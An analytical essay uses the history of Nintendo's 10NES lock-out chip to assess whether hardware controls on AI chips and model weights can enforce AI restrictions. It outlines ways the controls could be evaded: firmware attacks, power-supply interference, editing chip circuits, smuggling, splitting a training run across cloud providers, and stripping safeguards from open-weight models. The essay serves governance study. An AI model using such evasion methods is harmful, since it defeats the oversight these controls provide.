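The history of the 10NES can support a pessimistic argument about AI or an optimistic one. The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. People who possess a device can remove its built-in controls.
2. The people whom AI restrictions target will possess the chips or the weights.
3. Once some of them remove the control, the restriction fails.

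If all three are true, built-in controls cannot enforce deployment restrictions on AI.

Nobody seems to have published this argument with the 10NES as its example. The closest version is an essay by Rohlf (2024), who writes about computer security. He called hardware controls on AI chips "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management, but did not mention Nintendo and left open whether anyone could build a good enough control. Prado did start from consoles, but drew lessons for medical devices and industrial systems.

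### Removing a control takes time and money

Mailland wrote of the 10NES that, given time, "every lock can be unlocked without the official key". Bruce Schneier also doubts that computers can be made hack-proof, and there is newer evidence from data centres. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a computer security blog, examined the protected areas of processors that many AI proposals rely on, and concluded that the hardware at their base has "a demonstrated shelf life". The blogger believes in the technology, which makes this admission more credible.

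But a lock that will eventually be broken may still last as long as it is needed, because AI chips go out of date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for developing the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. If the successor appears two years after a chip goes on sale, a control on frontier training needs to hold for roughly five or six years. That is demanding, and the 10NES held for only about three years, but the Xbox One held for twelve.

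Delay is less useful when a rule restricts how a model is used, because old chips can still run finished models, and better methods let them do more each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so chips too old to train a leading model can still adapt one.

The premise also leaves out how much it costs to remove the control from many devices. Rohlf wanted this cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, so that breaking one chip would not make it cheap to break others of the same kind. One way is to derive a different key for each chip from tiny irregularities in its silicon, so that an attacker would have to extract the keys one chip at a time.

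Suppose, for illustration, that a technician needs a month to extract the key from one chip. Freeing 10,000 chips would then take more than 800 years of labour, which would deter almost any company. If each key took two days, 80 technicians could finish in a year. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because manufacturers have not built the chips. Both figures are consistent with the premise that people who possess a device can remove its controls, so the premise alone does not show whether removing them from thousands of chips would be practical.

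### What a state can afford

A government may gain a military advantage by defeating the controls on AI chips, a much larger reward than the few hundred dollars a console owner saves on games by defeating a lock. Rohlf expects a government to spend far more on the attempt than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how attacks would differ by attacker. A company trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for firmware mistakes. A well-funded criminal group could also interfere with the power supply of selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy. A state with its own semiconductor laboratories could take chips apart and edit their circuits. The paper claims that even a state could not economically do this to thousands of chips, but that depends on how long each chip takes. A large country could employ 800 technicians for a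 year if it had enough machines and skilled people, so the claim is most likely to hold if the work is slow, uses scarce equipment and ruins many of the chips.

A state would probably try an easier route first. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Analysts estimate that more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. A buyer on this scale may be able to find chips without the control. Rohlf expects state attackers to target the control's source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it. Atari Games similarly got the code for Nintendo's lock-out chip from the Copyright Office.

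Tamper-evident chips can help verify what a government has done so far, but they cannot stop it from breaking a promise about future use once it no longer minds being caught. To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can reach the control. False alarms would be expensive, because each one would destroy an honest owner's chip.

### Who holds the chips and the weights

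The second premise is false for most people who use AI through a hosted model, because they have neither the chips nor the weights. A rule against asking such a model for help with burglary may apply to millions of people who have no device to open.

Cloud customers can still evade the rule by deceiving the provider. They can also divide a job among several cloud companies so that none of them notices how large it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could in theory hide a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate runs of about 10^22. The companies can counter this by sharing information about their customers. A stronger lock on the chips would not help, because the customer has no physical access to them.

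The premise is true of a company or government that runs its own data centre. But inspectors can visit a declared data centre and look for altered chips, whereas an NES owner could work on his console at home without anyone knowing. Inspections require the owner's cooperation, however, and smugglers do not declare where their chips are. This leaves three groups whose possession of chips or weights is a serious problem: smugglers, governments that refuse inspection, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

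Ordinary computer owners might become a fourth. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated this in response to a post defending the regulation of AI chips. One reader objected to having "DRM on my hardware" and said he bought AMD's graphics cards partly because Nvidia's had the mining limiter. Others replied that frontier training uses specialised chips, so regulators could leave home computers alone. One of them said the plan under discussion would restrict consumer chips only if their production seemed likely to roughly double.

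Another reader answered that general-purpose hardware eventually overtakes specialised hardware from a few years earlier. If he is right, a fixed limit on dangerous training would one day have to cover machines in people's homes. Regulators would then face the same problem as Nintendo, with millions of owners whom nobody can inspect. They could avoid this by controlling only the most powerful current chips, but they would have to accept that older frontier models become easier to train.

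### How much leakage each purpose can bear

Rohlf put the third premise strongly. He wrote that unless every chip covered by the rules has the control, there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will use the ones without it. That follows if the adversary can get enough uncontrolled chips, and how many are enough depends on what the adversary wants to do with them.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells a million devices with a built-in control, and owners remove it from 2% of them, or 20,000.

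| Purpose of the control | Effect of 20,000 modified devices | How much leakage the purpose can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting licence fees on games | At $100 in fees per console, a loss of at most $2 million out of $100 million | A lot, as long as most customers still pay |
| Limiting large computing clusters | A cluster of 20,000 unrestricted chips if one owner has them all | Some, if the chips are scattered |
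| Keeping a dangerous model's safeguards in place | Little worse than one modified copy | None, if the first person to remove them shares the result |

For the limit on clusters, the percentage matters less than who has the chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one owner with all 20,000 could reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about two weeks. If 2,000 owners had ten chips each, each owner would need 79 years. Training over the internet could combine some of the scattered chips, but it has so far produced models much smaller than the leading ones.

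For model weights, even a tiny failure rate is too high. Suppose a million people hold a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of removing its safeguards and sharing the result. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so is about 37%. A small group can still be likely to leak an altered copy. With 100 holders who each have a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is about 13%.

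Export controls show that leakage can be tolerable for one purpose and not for another. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would be around 10% of the country's capacity for training AI, though other estimates reach 40%. If the 10% figure is right, a control that halved the smuggling would have cut China's training capacity by about 5%. This might be worthwhile for a government that wants to slow a rival down. But the remaining 70,000 chips would still be more than enough for a large training run, so the same control would fail if it was meant to prevent any such run.

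The pessimistic conclusion also depends on what "enforce" means. If it means preventing every violation, the argument is probably right about chips and weights controlled by hostile users, but hardly any law meets that standard. Police enforce speed limits even though many drivers speed. If it means keeping violations low enough for the rule to serve its purpose, the pessimist has to show that even a few modified devices would defeat that particular purpose. The pessimist can usually show this for a dangerous open-weight model, but a limit on clusters also requires evidence about who has the chips.

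### The 10NES as a commercial success

The same history supports the optimistic argument that a built-in control can remain effective even after people have learned to defeat it. Rivals imitated and jammed the 10NES, yet Nintendo kept its power over publishers for as long as the NES was its main product.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc*, a summary of the 1992 ruling, credits the lock-out chip with Nintendo's ability to "exact licensing fees" from publishers. Tedium (2017), an online newsletter, calls it the secret to Nintendo's control of the game market. Supporters of controls on AI chips argue similarly from newer devices. CNAS (2024) mentions hardware that many video games use to prevent cheating, and hardware that lets Google verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The Google example is weak evidence about hostile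 owners, because Google runs those data centres and wants the check to work. The games are a better comparison, because the player who has the device may be the one trying to cheat.

Nintendo's sales fit the optimistic account. Lunney (1989), in *Atari Games v. Nintendo*, put Nintendo's share of the American home video game market at 74% in 1988, or about $1.7 billion of an estimated $2.3 billion. For 1989, the first full year after Tengen's announcement, Nintendo projected a 77% share of $3.4 billion, or about $2.6 billion. Nintendo did remain far ahead. David Sheff wrote in a 1993 history, quoted in MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario*, that Sega had less than 10 to 15% of the market through 1991.

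Licensed games also greatly outnumbered unlicensed ones. Nintendo had 36 licensees and more than 100 games when Lunney wrote. Licensed games for the NES and its Japanese version eventually numbered about 1,370, roughly half of which came out only in Japan. American Video Entertainment, one of the companies that jammed the lock, published 19. It was only one of several unlicensed publishers, and counts of games do not measure sales.

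Publishers' behaviour is better evidence of Nintendo's power over them than its market share is. People needed an NES to play Tengen's cartridges, so a successful Tengen game might have sold more consoles while depriving Nintendo of its licence fee. Atari Games, which had gone to the most trouble to escape Nintendo's licence, accepted a new one in 1994.

### What kept publishers paying

The chip's own effect is clearest in the three years before Tengen broke the lock. Lunney records that nobody broke it until December 1988, so every publisher that wanted to sell NES games needed a licence, as the chip's designers intended. Nintendo could not have achieved this in court, because it had no patent on the lock until January 1989 and its contracts did not bind outsiders.

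Japan provides a rough comparison, because Nintendo's console there had no lock. By the beginning of 1985 the company was reporting a 90% share of the Japanese market, and outside publishers were already paying it royalties. So Nintendo didn't need the chip to dominate a market or collect fees. But it let several early Japanese publishers manufacture their own cartridges, whereas in America it made every licensed cartridge and limited how many games each company could release. The chip probably did more to secure those stricter terms than the fees, though the two markets also differed in other ways, including America's recent video game crash.

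The contracts' two-year exclusivity rule kept licensees' games off Sega's consoles, which protected Nintendo's market share in a way no chip in an NES could. Publishers also got around their contracts while the lock still worked. In 1988 Konami set up a second company, Ultra, to release another five games a year. Because of the lock, Ultra still needed Nintendo to make its cartridges, so Nintendo could have enforced its five-game limit by refusing, but it did not.

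Mailland gives the lawyers most of the credit for Nintendo's success and thinks they did more for the company than Mario. A court order in 1991, not a better lock, stopped Tengen from selling its NES games. Tengen's *Tetris* disappeared for a reason unrelated to the lock. Nintendo had obtained the rights to the game, which, as Tedium explains, led to a separate legal battle. A court order forced Tengen to recall its version, while Nintendo's sold about 8 million copies. Mailland's account of Tengen's end is persuasive, but Tengen's cartridges had been on sale for more than two years before the 1991 order, and Nintendo had stayed dominant throughout.

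Shops may explain part of that. In March 1989, according to Lunney, a judge barred Nintendo, at least for a time, from bringing patent suits against retailers that sold Tengen's cartridges. That removed one legal risk, but shops still had to consider what Nintendo might do to their supplies. MuckRock quotes Sheff's account that Nintendo froze shipments to a chain that had reportedly cut the price of the NES by a few cents and advertised the cut. In 1991 Nintendo settled a price-fixing case with state attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay 39 states $4.75 million and to give customers up to $25 million in $5 coupons, valid only for NES games.

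Those allegations concerned discounts, not unlicensed games, so they do not prove that Nintendo punished shops for stocking Tengen's games. But they do show why a shop might have been careful, since it risked losing its most popular toy. That threat would have been just as strong if the console had no lock.

The optimistic argument therefore overstates the chip's importance after 1988. By then Nintendo also had its patent, its contracts, and a product that shops and publishers depended on. A regulator of AI chips would have similar leverage over some owners. An American cloud company has assets that a court can seize, and it wants to buy next year's chips, so even a flawed lock could help keep it compliant.

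A foreign government has much less to fear from American courts, but it may still want the next generation of chips. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 70% to 95%, a range that includes Nintendo's 74% share of its own market in 1988. He points out that America would lose this leverage if China developed good alternatives. A publisher that disliked Nintendo's terms could not realistically build a rival console, but China is investing heavily in its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up that effort. It also cites conflicting judgements of China's progress, which range from generations behind in important manufacturing equipment to near parity with recent Western chips. It is therefore hard to say how long the leverage will last.
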